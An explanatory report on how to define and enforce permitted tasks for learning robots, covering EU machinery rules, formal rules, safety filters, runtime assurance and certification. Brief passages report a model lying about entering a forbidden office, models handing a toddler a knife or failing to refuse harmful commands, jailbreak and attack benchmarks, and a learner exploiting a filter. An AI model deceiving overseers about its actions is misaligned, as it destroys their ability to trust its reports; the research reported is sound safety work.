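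Chapter 3 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation already has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which means mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions in its travelling and working area without an operator's constant involvement. If the maker puts the warehouse arm on wheels and gives it such a mode, then depending on the risk assessment, it must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both. The instructions must describe the travelling areas, working areas and danger zones.

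An enclosed zone is the easier limit to justify for a robot that learns, because the fence works the same way whatever route the robot takes. Detecting people lets the robot share an aisle with them, but the distance it must keep from them then increases with its speed. If the base rolls at 1 m/s, swinging the arm forward at another 1 m/s raises that minimum distance from 0.99 to 1.21 metres when both brake at 4 m/s².

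Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor, who doesn't have to watch all the time. The information must show the machine's operation and position fully and accurately, and warn of dangerous situations that need a person to step in. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when they can see the area directly or through cameras and the protective devices are working. The machine's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving commands. So a maker can't rely on an attentive supervisor to make up for a weak detector, and the supervisor can't use the supervisory function to assign new tasks.

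### Harm without a dangerous movement

Limits on a robot's space, speed and contact force can miss dangers from the objects it carries. A robot could carry a kitchen knife across a room at walking pace, slow down near a toddler and hold it out, all without breaking any of these limits. A cup of scalding tea poses a similar danger, and the slower the robot moves, the less likely it is to trip a motion limit.

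In December 2026, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, in six everyday scenarios for *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. The models first responded to the scenarios as written hypotheticals, then controlled a simulated robot in them. They nearly always behaved well in the written version, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

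The scenarios were meant to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The gap between the two formats is the more important result, because a maker who relied on written questions to show that a robot understands its permitted tasks would be testing the wrong thing.

In another scenario, the robot wasn't supposed to enter a private office. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having gone in, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. If a certificate bars a robot from certain rooms, recorded positions have to show that it stayed out, because the robot's own account is weak evidence.

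Robot standards mostly do not cover these harms. ISO excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, from part 2, along with consumer products and healthcare. These exclusions made sense when an engineer chose the load and the public stayed outside the safety fence. Robots that take spoken requests from anyone nearby need some other limit on what they do.

### Lists of skills, objects and tools

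The simplest way to define a task is to list what the robot may do, to which objects and with which tools. The warehouse arm, for example, may only pick up closed cardboard boxes of up to 10 kg with the suction gripper and move them between a specified conveyor and specified pallets. An inspector can check a list this short, and after an accident there is little room to dispute whether the arm was doing a permitted task.

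A list of permitted tasks grows quickly as a robot becomes more capable. A kitchen robot with 20 skills, 50 kinds of object and 10 places to work has 10,000 combinations. The maker has to approve combinations rather than separate entries. If carrying a cup, boiling water and handing things to a child were each approved separately, the robot could be allowed to hand a child a cup of boiling water.

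Another gap arises when developers limit a robot's tools but not the instructions those tools accept. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind planning model that works by calling tools the developer declares in advance. In a demonstration with Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, the tools included navigation and arm movement. A developer can also declare a vision-language-action model as a tool, and such a model accepts instructions in ordinary language. A list containing only that model would still permit any instruction the planner can write. To limit the task, the developer has to limit the instructions too, for instance by letting the planner fill in only approved objects and places.

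### Formal rules over sequences

A list doesn't capture order. The warehouse arm may lift a box and may open its gripper, but it shouldn't open the gripper while the box hangs over the conveyor. Temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about time, can express this:

always (carrying → (not release until on_pallet))

For example, a rule can require that whenever the arm is carrying a box, it must not let go until the box is on the pallet. If a plan is given as a sequence of steps, a computer can check exactly whether it follows the rule before the robot moves. Unlike a list of plans, the rule also applies to plans that nobody thought of when writing it.

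RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots that use language models, translates general safety rules into temporal logic specific to the robot's surroundings. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) compared it with a new planner, RuleGraph, on a benchmark of 70 cases. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the language model, RoboGuard failed to stop 10% of attacks and completed 73% of tasks. RuleGraph stopped every attack and completed every task. To check that RuleGraph wasn't stopping attacks by refusing everything, the developers also gave it 40 harmless instructions, and it completed all of them.

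These results are very good, but the test was small. With no failures in 70 independent cases, the true failure rate could still be about 4%. The harder problem is that the logic relies on perception, so the rule about the gripper is only as reliable as the robot's judgement that the box is on the pallet. Hansen and Xu asked Gemini Robotics ER 2 to sort video frames into five equal stages of task progress, and it was right 57.4% of the time. That was better than competing models, but at that accuracy even a formally perfect rule would often be applied to the wrong stage of the task. A weight sensor under the pallet would be a better way to detect the box, but there is no equally simple sensor to detect that the child is about to reach for the cup.

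### Written rules

People who talk to a robot will ask for things that no engineer put on a list or into a formula. Some developers therefore give the robot rules in ordinary language, such as never handing a person a knife blade first, and have a model apply those rules to each request.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a set of such rules a constitution. They generated constitutions automatically from real-world data, including hospital reports of injuries, and built the first ASIMOV benchmark, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, to test them. The highest alignment rate they report is 84.3%, so even the best combination got roughly one judgement in six wrong.

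That is useful as an additional check but far too weak to be the boundary itself. Written rules can cover requests that nobody foresaw, but they are the easiest kind to misread or argue around. A sensible maker would use a list to decide which kinds of work the robot may do, add formal rules where the order of steps matters and sensors can supply the facts, and use written rules for the rest.

### Testing a robot's judgement

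Google DeepMind has kept extending ASIMOV. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests whether models understand ordinary physical dangers, such as a box that is too heavy to lift or a hot coffee that shouldn't go to a child. Its three parts test whether models can judge the risk and severity of injuries from text or images, whether they respect a particular robot's physical limits, such as its reach and force, and whether they notice danger developing in a video. Eide and Holt report that every major model broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to reason about the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all since replaced by newer ones.

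In July 2026 DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planning model that directs an action model. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This is closer to the legal question than a quiz about injuries, because a robot that must stay within a defined task has to recognise when a request falls outside it.

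DeepMind announced ASIMOV-Agentic without headline scores, but it did publish results for two related tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells customer-service software, sets them out:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
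| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, so the improvement took about four months. Before then, two general-purpose models did better on both tests than DeepMind's robotics model. A customer who assumed that a newer or more specialised model must be safer would have been right only after ER 1.6 was released.

Even 93.0% is far below what a safety function needs. The warehouse arm must begin to stop when a person is about 1 metre away. Utomo adds that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one camera frame per second. If the arm relied on those frames to detect people, its reaction time could be 1 second instead of 0.1, and the minimum distance at 1 m/s would grow from 0.99 to about 3.3 metres. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the models' tendency to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". These scores are evidence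 about the models' judgement, and the arm still needs a scanner to measure distance.

AI models controlling real robot arms have often failed to refuse plainly harmful instructions, which should be easier to recognize than subtle ones. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which the group Robocurve repeatedly asked three models controlling two-armed robots to carry out five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one task. A later test, *Inspect Robots* (2026), gave six models four of the RoboHarm instructions. Four of the six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. The harm in that instruction is clear from its wording, but if an instruction is dangerous only because of what is on the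 burner, the model has to check the burner to recognize the danger.

DeepMind's latest addition, the ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark, tests whether people can persuade a robot to break its rules. DeepMind released it on 10 November 2026 and reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

### Can a general-purpose robot have a defined task?

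Makers of humanoids advertise robots that can do almost anything a person asks. Letting the maker define the task as "general household and warehouse work" would make the duty to stay within it meaningless, but requiring the maker to list every task would mean the robot is no longer general-purpose.

The European Union defines machinery as linked parts joined together "for a specific application". A machine that lacks only the software for the specific application its maker foresees still counts as machinery. A product that can't perform a specific application by itself, and is only meant to go into other machinery, is partly completed machinery. ISO puts industrial robots in this class in part 1, and whoever builds one into a working cell then has to define its use. A humanoid that can pick up a broom and start sweeping on the day it arrives probably doesn't fit this class.

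The best available approach is to define the task by application rather than by the robot's general ability. Le Fil Robotique similarly advises buyers to decide first where the robot will work, what it will do, with whom and under what conditions, because the same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job. Eide and Holt would formalise this by authorising a specific robot for specific work at a specific site, separately from testing its model.

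A definition of a permitted task is precise enough if two inspectors who watch the same recording would agree on whether the robot left its task. "Helps in the kitchen" is too vague, but "carries closed containers, under 2 kg and below 45 °C, between these two counters while no child is in the room" is precise enough. The second definition uses measurable properties, so it covers containers the robot has never seen, and it forbids everything it doesn't mention.

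The definition also has to be detailed enough to match the evidence. Utomo's post includes DeepMind's results for a five-fingered hand that succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. A customer would consider both part of changing a bulb. A maker who had tested only the removal would have very little reason to include "changes light bulbs" in the definition.

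This approach works best in factories and warehouses, where an engineer knows the site and can write the definition. However, a robot capable of a thousand tasks may be allowed to do only a dozen, and each addition means more work for the engineer. Homes have no such engineer, so the maker of a household robot would have to write one definition for millions of kitchens, probably by excluding hazards such as blades, hot liquids and heavy objects. The robot would then need to recognise those hazards itself. If it mistook a paring knife for a butter knife, it would go outside its defined task, and its own records would not show that it had.

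## How can fixed safeguards hold a changing controller within its limits?

A maker who has defined a robot's limits still has to enforce them on a controller that may change every week. The common solution is to treat the learned controller as untrusted and put a small program that engineers have verified between it and the motors. This program checks whether each command the controller proposes would keep the robot within its limits. If a command wouldn't, the program either alters it or hands control to a backup controller, a simple verified program that brings the robot to a safe state. A program that alters commands is called a safety filter.

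The check doesn't depend on how the learned controller produced its command, so the engineers' proof still applies after the controller learns something new. This makes the design the most practical way for a robot that learns in service to meet the European rule on hazardous changes. But the proof rests on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and most problems arise from those assumptions.

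### From factory upgrades to aircraft

The design is older than learned robot controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described a version called Simplex for factories that kept outdated software because a bad upgrade could stop production. In one anecdote, a research department had shown on a pilot plant that a small software change would improve yield and quality. The line manager refused it because the last attempt to modify that code had stopped the whole process.

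Critical systems at the time often ran the same program on several computers and followed the majority. This doesn't help with upgrades, because even a good new version has no effect if only a minority of the computers run it, and if the majority run it, a bug can make the system fail. Simplex instead allows the controllers to differ, provided each keeps the plant within the same safe states. For machines that are not safe when they fail, a trusted safety unit handles the new software's communication with everything else, so a faulty program can't bypass the unit.

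Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on a personal computer that balanced an upright pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs. The changes could improve the balancing but not worsen it. Sha later restated the principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes the principle as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one.

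Aviation engineers call the same approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The untrusted controller here was a person, but the system's response didn't depend on why the aircraft was diving, so it would have worked the same way with a neural network at the controls. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller.

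The standards organisation ASTM International has written the design into a standard numbered F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) covered only how drones fly. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) widened this to aircraft systems more generally, though still mainly with drones in mind. It requires four verified parts around the unverified one:

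- An input manager checks that sensor data is plausible and consistent.
- A safety monitor watches for behaviour that is heading out of bounds.
- A switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- A recovery function supplies safe commands when the monitor calls for them.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches its limits, so the designer sets a threshold inside them that triggers recovery. If the aircraft still crosses the outer limit, the safeguard has failed. The safeguard works only in states where some monitor can detect the problem and some recovery function can fix it, and the designer has to calculate which states those are. For the warehouse arm, a scanner that detects people 4 metres away doesn't help when the arm is carrying too much to brake.

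ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification as a benefit of runtime assurance, since a designer can revise the unverified part with few changes to the approval. It also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. When ASTM wrote the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions, so following the standard could support a case for approval but did not guarantee it.

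### Which states are safe

A robot can be within all its limits and still be past saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep the machine within its limits for ever:

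x(t₀) ∈ safe set ⇒ x(t) ∈ safe set for all t ≥ t₀

Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed. The safe set depends on the limits, the brakes and the backup controller. A safeguard has to keep the robot in the safe set, and engineers have several ways to do that.

### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from rules in temporal logic, the same language that can forbid the warehouse arm to open its gripper over the conveyor. An engineer writes the rule and a coarse model of everything the surroundings might do. A computer then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings move and the robot responds, and finds every state from which the robot can keep obeying the rule whatever the surroundings do. While the robot works, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

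The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and out at up to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, stops the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 could drain after the valve closes. Nobody had to work out these thresholds by hand. Between them, a learned controller can do whatever saves the most energy.

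A shield can give the learned controller a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can let the controller choose and then replace any unsafe choice. Replacement works even if the controller has finished training and has no information about the shield. Both methods suit choices between separate actions, such as gripping and releasing, better than continuous joint motion.

### Control barrier functions

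For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function, written h(x). It is positive while the robot is within its limits and zero at the boundary, so it measures the remaining margin. The filter enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left. Among all the commands u that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command u_L, by minimising ‖u − u_L‖².

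Let h be the warehouse arm's distance from the edge of its permitted space, with α set to 4 per second. The arm may approach the edge at up to 1 m/s from 25 centimetres away, but only 0.4 m/s from 10 centimetres away. Suppose that at 10 centimetres the learned controller commands 0.8 m/s towards the edge and 0.5 m/s along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the edge to 0.4 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the arm keeps working while it slows down.

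α has to match the brakes. An arm that follows this rule decelerates at α times its speed, which at 1 m/s is 4 m/s². If its brakes can just manage that, α = 4 is the highest safe value. With α = 8, the filter would let the arm keep its full speed until 12.5 centimetres from the edge and then require 8 m/s². The brakes couldn't deliver that, so the arm could cross the line even though the filter's mathematics was correct.

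### Reachability and predictive filters

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a system could get into. One version works backwards from the forbidden states to find all the states from which the robot might be unable to avoid them. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. The filter lets the learned controller act freely inside this set and starts an avoiding manoeuvre at its edge. The difficulty is the amount of computation. With 100 grid points for each variable, a system with one position and one speed needs 10,000 points, while a six-jointed arm, with twelve variables, needs 10²⁴.

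Calculating forwards over a fraction of a second takes much less computation. If a person's hand can move at up to 2 m/s and the robot's arm needs 0.35 seconds to stop, the hand could be anywhere within 0.7 metres of its present position by the time the arm stops. The filter calculates the space the arm would sweep in the same time and lets the arm continue only if the two spaces don't overlap.

A predictive safety filter also looks a short way ahead, but it searches for a whole escape plan. At each step it solves

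minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖², subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), every xᵢ within limits, and x_N a safe stopped state

where f is a model of how the robot moves and N is the number of steps in the plan. The robot carries out only the first command, u₀, and then the filter plans again. If it can't find a new plan in time, the robot follows the rest of the old one, which ends in a stop. A robot that starts from a safe stop therefore always has a safe way to stop again, and nobody has to map the full safe set in advance.

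| Method | Guarantee | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | The robot never breaks the written rule, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a breach | The coarse model includes everything the surroundings can do |
| Control barrier function | A robot that starts in the safe set stays in it | The state and shapes are exact, the robot carries out the corrected command, and such a command always exists |
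| Reachability | No forbidden contact, whatever people do within the assumed bounds | People move no faster, and the robot brakes no worse, than assumed |
| Predictive safety filter | A plan that ends in a safe stop always exists | The robot moves as the model predicts, and being stopped is safe |

Alshiekh and colleagues make explicit that the proof depends on the model of the surroundings. In their game, the robot wins automatically if the surroundings do something that the model rules out. If a burst pipe pours 5 litres per second into the tank, and the model rules out that rate, the tank may overflow without contradicting the proof.

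### When the machine no longer matches its model

The warehouse arm shows how such a guarantee can survive new learning and still fail. Let d be the distance to a boundary, t the delay before the brakes act and a the braking deceleration. The filter allows a speed v only if

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

With 0.3 metres to the boundary, a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed allowed is 1.2 m/s. At that speed, the arm travels 0.12 metres during the delay and 0.18 metres while braking, so it stops exactly at the boundary. The arm would still stop there if the maker replaced the learned controller with one that commands full speed at every moment.

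Now suppose the arm has learned to pick up the heavy tins of paint, which halve its braking to 2 m/s². The filter still allows 1.2 m/s, but the arm now needs 0.48 metres to stop. It crosses the boundary at about 0.85 m/s and stops 0.18 metres past it. The arm's separate limit of 1 m/s would reduce the overshoot to 0.05 metres but not prevent it.

Learning caused this failure without changing the filter. The learned controller chose a new object, and the object changed the machine that the filter's equation describes. The maker therefore has to verify the filter and also stop the controller from making the filter's assumptions false as it learns.

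One remedy is to design for the worst case. If the filter always assumes braking at 2 m/s², it limits the arm to 0.91 m/s at the same distance. The arm then stops in time with either load, but moves more slowly than necessary with light boxes. Hobbs and colleagues describe this remedy more generally as replacing the single model of the machine with one that includes a range of possible behaviour. The maker could also weigh each load with a safety-rated sensor and refuse anything outside the range that the filter assumes. Monitoring is needed to detect other failed assumptions, such as worn brakes.

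### A robot arm beside a moving person

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) tested reachability combined with ready-made stopping plans on a simulated six-jointed arm. The arm learned by trial and error to reach a target while a simulated person walked up to the same table and used a wrench. The person's movements came from a motion-capture recording, with varied starting times and positions.

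The learned controller chose an intermediate goal five times a second, and the safeguard checked the motion 250 times a second. Each check covered every place the person's body could reach before the arm stopped, assuming that none of the person's joints moved faster than 2 m/s. If the arm's path crossed that space, the arm followed the last stopping plan that had passed the check. A check took about half a millisecond on a laptop.

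With random targets, the unprotected arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes and the protected arm had none. Both reached the target about 65% of the time, so the safeguard had almost no effect on the success rate. In roughly another 10% of episodes, the person walked into the protected arm after it had stopped, which the method allows.

In a second experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unprotected arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% after that, and it never learned to get past the person. The protected arm learned to do so because crashes didn't end its episodes before it had learned anything useful.

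This is very good evidence that a safeguard can hold while a controller is still learning. But the simulation gave the program accurate positions for the person's joints, and the person's movements all came from a single recording. Warehouses don't have motion-capture cameras, and their workers don't repeat one fixed set of movements. Thumm and Althoff note that light curtains could replace the cameras, but the robot would then have to move more cautiously.

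### Filters around vision-language-action models

More recent experiments put filters around vision-language-action models. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AEGIS. A separate vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, and a detector and depth cameras locate it. The filter then surrounds the obstacle and the gripper with egg-shaped zones called ellipsoids, and a control barrier function keeps the two apart. The test consisted of 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects in the way.

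AEGIS protects only the gripper and assumes the obstacle stays where it started. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked the obstacle as it moved. The trials covered five patterns of motion and a stationary obstacle. Both filters worked with the same model, π0.5, without retraining it.

| Experiment | Result | No filter | Filter |
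|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| | Task completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| | Task completed, long tasks only | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Agarwal | No collision | 34.4% | 72.7% |
| | Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| | Task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |

A filter can raise task success by keeping the arm from knocking things over, since fallen objects often block its way. But the filter can also reduce success. Hu and colleagues observed that it sometimes pushed the arm to heights that were rare in the model's training data, and the model then behaved erratically and couldn't get back to the task. That may be why success fell on long tasks, which give the arm more chances to end up somewhere unfamiliar.

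Agarwal's test found a similar drawback that the average doesn't show. In scenes with a stationary obstacle, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm. A small physical arm was also tested in 16 episodes with the filter and 16 without. With the filter, it touched the obstacle 3 times instead of 11 and completed 11 tasks instead of 13. A warehouse manager whose robots leave that many tasks unfinished will be tempted to switch the filter off.

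When a safety filter intervenes affects how much it interferes with the robot's task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that had to lift a bag without spilling its contents. A filter that intervened only at the last moment prevented both the spill and the lift. A smoother filter raised the rate of safe, completed tasks on the physical robot from 38% to 80%.

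Another option is to build the limits into the step that generates the movement. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) compared such a method with AEGIS. Averaged over the eight scenarios in one group of tasks, the robot using this method avoided collisions 84% of the time, against 75% for AEGIS, and completed 86% of tasks, against 80%, but it took about 50% more steps. A safeguard inside the generating step is also tied more closely to the model, so a maker would probably have to recheck it after replacing the model, whereas a filter outside the model avoids that work.

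None of these filters is nearly as reliable as a safety function. Agarwal used a strict test, counting a collision whenever the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre, but even counting only actual contact, the filtered arm hit the obstacle in 13.2% of episodes. For now, these filters can protect crockery, but the warehouse arm still needs its scanner to protect people.

### Filters that rely on learned perception

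Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper can't touch the obstacle if the program identifies the right object and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to failures of those conditions, such as naming the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. If a learned detector supplies the filter's data, the maker has verified the filter's calculations but not the accuracy of that data.

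*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports the same weakness. Filters given the true positions of obstacles completed more tasks than filters working from images and language, and they had a similar number of collisions or fewer. In grabbing and wiping tasks, the image-based filters still had many collisions.

However, Agarwal's measurements suggest that poor perception explains only some of the collisions. In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest, the arm collided in 46.0% of episodes with no filter and in 22.4% with the camera-based filter. When the program received the obstacle's exact shape and motion, the rate was still 18.4%, so better cameras would have removed only about a fifth of the remaining collisions. Other likely causes include the unprotected elbow and upper arm, and the filter's approximate model of how the forearm moves.

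Small errors in position were also tolerable. The filter kept 92% of its benefit when the protected zone was shifted by 25 millimetres, and 73% when it was shifted by 50 millimetres. Misidentifying the object is worse. In 6 of 624 episodes, the filter protected the wrong object because the naming model chose a plausible but incorrect phrase.

It is best to give the safeguard its own simple sensors. ASTM lets the recovery function use only data that has passed the input manager's checks, which can include comparing several independent sensors. The warehouse arm's laser scanner measures distance directly, without a model to recognise objects. By contrast, *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the vision-language-action model's own attention, meaning the parts of the image that the model weighs most heavily. This saves computation, but the filter might also miss a hazard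 that the model ignores.

If a maker relies on a learned detector for safety anyway, the stricter European assessment seems right, because the guarantee can't be more reliable than the detector.

### When no safe command is left

When a filter searches for the nearest safe command, there may not be one, for example because two people are approaching the arm from opposite sides or an obstacle has appeared inside the protected zone. In Agarwal's filter, the arm then carries out the learned controller's original command and records that it did so. This is acceptable in an experiment about knocking over bottles, but in a factory it would remove the protection when it was most needed.

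The remedy is to prepare the recovery in advance. In Thumm and Althoff's method, the arm starts a movement only if it already has a checked stopping plan that begins when the movement ends. ASTM similarly requires the recovery function's output to be available as soon as the monitor selects it, and the designer to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

This works only while the robot is in its safe set. If somebody pushes a pallet into the arm's path from half a metre away, there may be no command that prevents contact, and the robot can then only brake as hard as possible. The maker has to make such cases rare with fences and generous distances, and limit the harm from contact with low speed and padding.

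### Why the filter has to stay on

A robot that behaved perfectly throughout its training may still need its safety filter, because it learned with the filter in place. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a shield that replaces unsafe actions. If the learner receives the normal reward after a replacement, it has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, which may even become part of its best strategy. The warehouse arm might learn to command 3 m/s all the time because the filter always cuts this to a permitted speed. Without the filter, the arm would try to swing at 3 m/s.

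The learner could instead receive a penalty for each replaced action. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee final behaviour free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay active in both cases. Thumm and Althoff also tried training their unprotected arm with a large penalty for collisions, but it didn't improve the training.

Fleet learning makes this more serious. A shared model may learn on robots with one kind of filter and then run on robots with another, or on an older machine with none. A maker should therefore treat the filter as part of the approved robot and wire the motors to accept commands only through it, so that the robot stops if somebody removes the filter.

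Even a permanent filter should rarely need to correct the controller. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, and the model received no information about the corrections while it carried out its current sequence of movements. Feeding them back to the model could help it plan around an obstacle instead of continuing to choose movements that the filter has to correct.

### Robots that fall when they stop

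Most of these methods end by stopping the robot. The warehouse arm is bolted to the floor, and its joint brakes can hold it in place without power. A standing humanoid falls over when it loses power, so an emergency stop that cuts its motors could hurt the person who pressed the button. If the humanoid weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 620 joules, roughly 55 times the energy of a 10 kg box swinging at 1.5 m/s.

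Even a controlled stop needs space. In the standard simplified model of walking, a robot of that height moving at 1 m/s has to put a foot about 0.3 metres ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. If a pallet or a person's foot is in that spot, the robot has to step somewhere else or fall. The safe set of a walking robot therefore depends on the floor in front of it, so its safeguard has to check that there is somewhere to step before allowing the next stride.

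An F-16 can't stop in mid-air either, so its backup manoeuvre is to level the wings and climb. A humanoid's equivalent might be to take one more step, squat and then kneel before its motors switch off. Kneeling could lower the centre of mass to about 0.5 metres and cut the energy of a later fall by over 40%. The maker can also keep people outside the circle that the robot could hit if it fell. This is the simplest protection, but it defeats much of the purpose of building a robot to share spaces with people.

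The backup controller for such a robot has to keep the robot balanced, which requires working sensors, motors and power, and it is much harder to verify than a brake. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, partly address this problem by replacing advance verification of the backup controller with checks during operation. They proved that their design prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the neural networks controlling the planes sometimes issue unsafe commands. A robot maker might use similar checks with a learned balance controller as the backup. The checks would still need a model that correctly predicts whether the robot will fall, including when it is on a wet floor or carrying a box.

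The unpublished standard ISO 25785-1 should define a safe stop for industrial robots with actively controlled stability, which stay upright only because their motors keep correcting their balance. As of 21 September 2026, it had no announced publication date, according to Le Fil Robotique, and a new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in its final approval stage. Until these standards appear, each maker of a walking robot has to define a safe stop in its own risk assessment and defend that definition without a common test.

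## Should a robot stop learning once it is certified?

Even if a safety filter holds a robot to its speed and space limits, somebody still has to decide whether the robot should keep learning after approval. Aviation regulators want the model frozen when they approve it. Others would let the maker keep improving the model, but only through gated updates, which the maker tests before release. Robotics researchers who hope robots will improve on the job would let them keep learning in service, as long as fixed limits contain whatever they learn.

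Freezing and gated updates both let a designer replace a certified model, but they differ in how much review the new version needs. Under freezing, aviation regulators let a designer train a better model and submit it for a fresh approval. Supporters of gated updates want a lighter check, perhaps under a plan that the regulator approved with the original product, as in the predetermined change control plans used for medical devices. In-service learning is a bigger departure from freezing, because no version stays the same long enough for anyone to assess it.

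### Why aviation freezes its models

Aircraft engineers traditionally show that software is safe by tracing a requirement for the whole aircraft to one for a system, then to one for a piece of code. An assessor can follow these links in either direction. Machine learning software can't be traced this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, gives the example of a neural network with thousands of weights, each used in basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher requirement.

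The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance, which shifts the focus of proof from the code to the data and the training (Aviation Today, 2021). The developer has to show that the data sets are correct, complete and representative, and that the training and its verification were sound. The hardest part is guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on new data.

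The maker of the warehouse arm would first specify that the arm will handle closed boxes of up to 10 kg, in a given range of light and on a given type of floor. The maker would then collect examples covering that range, including difficult cases such as a crushed box at dusk. It would train the model on some of the examples and test it on others not used in training. Finally, it would check that the model on the robot's own computer behaves like the one that passed the test.

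EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. That makes in-service learning very hard to assess with this method. The examples the arm will learn from next March don't exist when it is approved, so nobody can check whether they are representative. If the arm spends March on a night shift with no people around, its new data will poorly represent its work as a whole. The 2024 edition of EASA's non-binding guidance covers models trained offline and frozen at approval, but not adaptive or online learning.

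The FAA makes the same distinction and calls a frozen model "learned AI". The designer can assure the safety of such a model before use, like any other part of the design. The designer may record data in service, train the model further and deploy a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often updates can be released.

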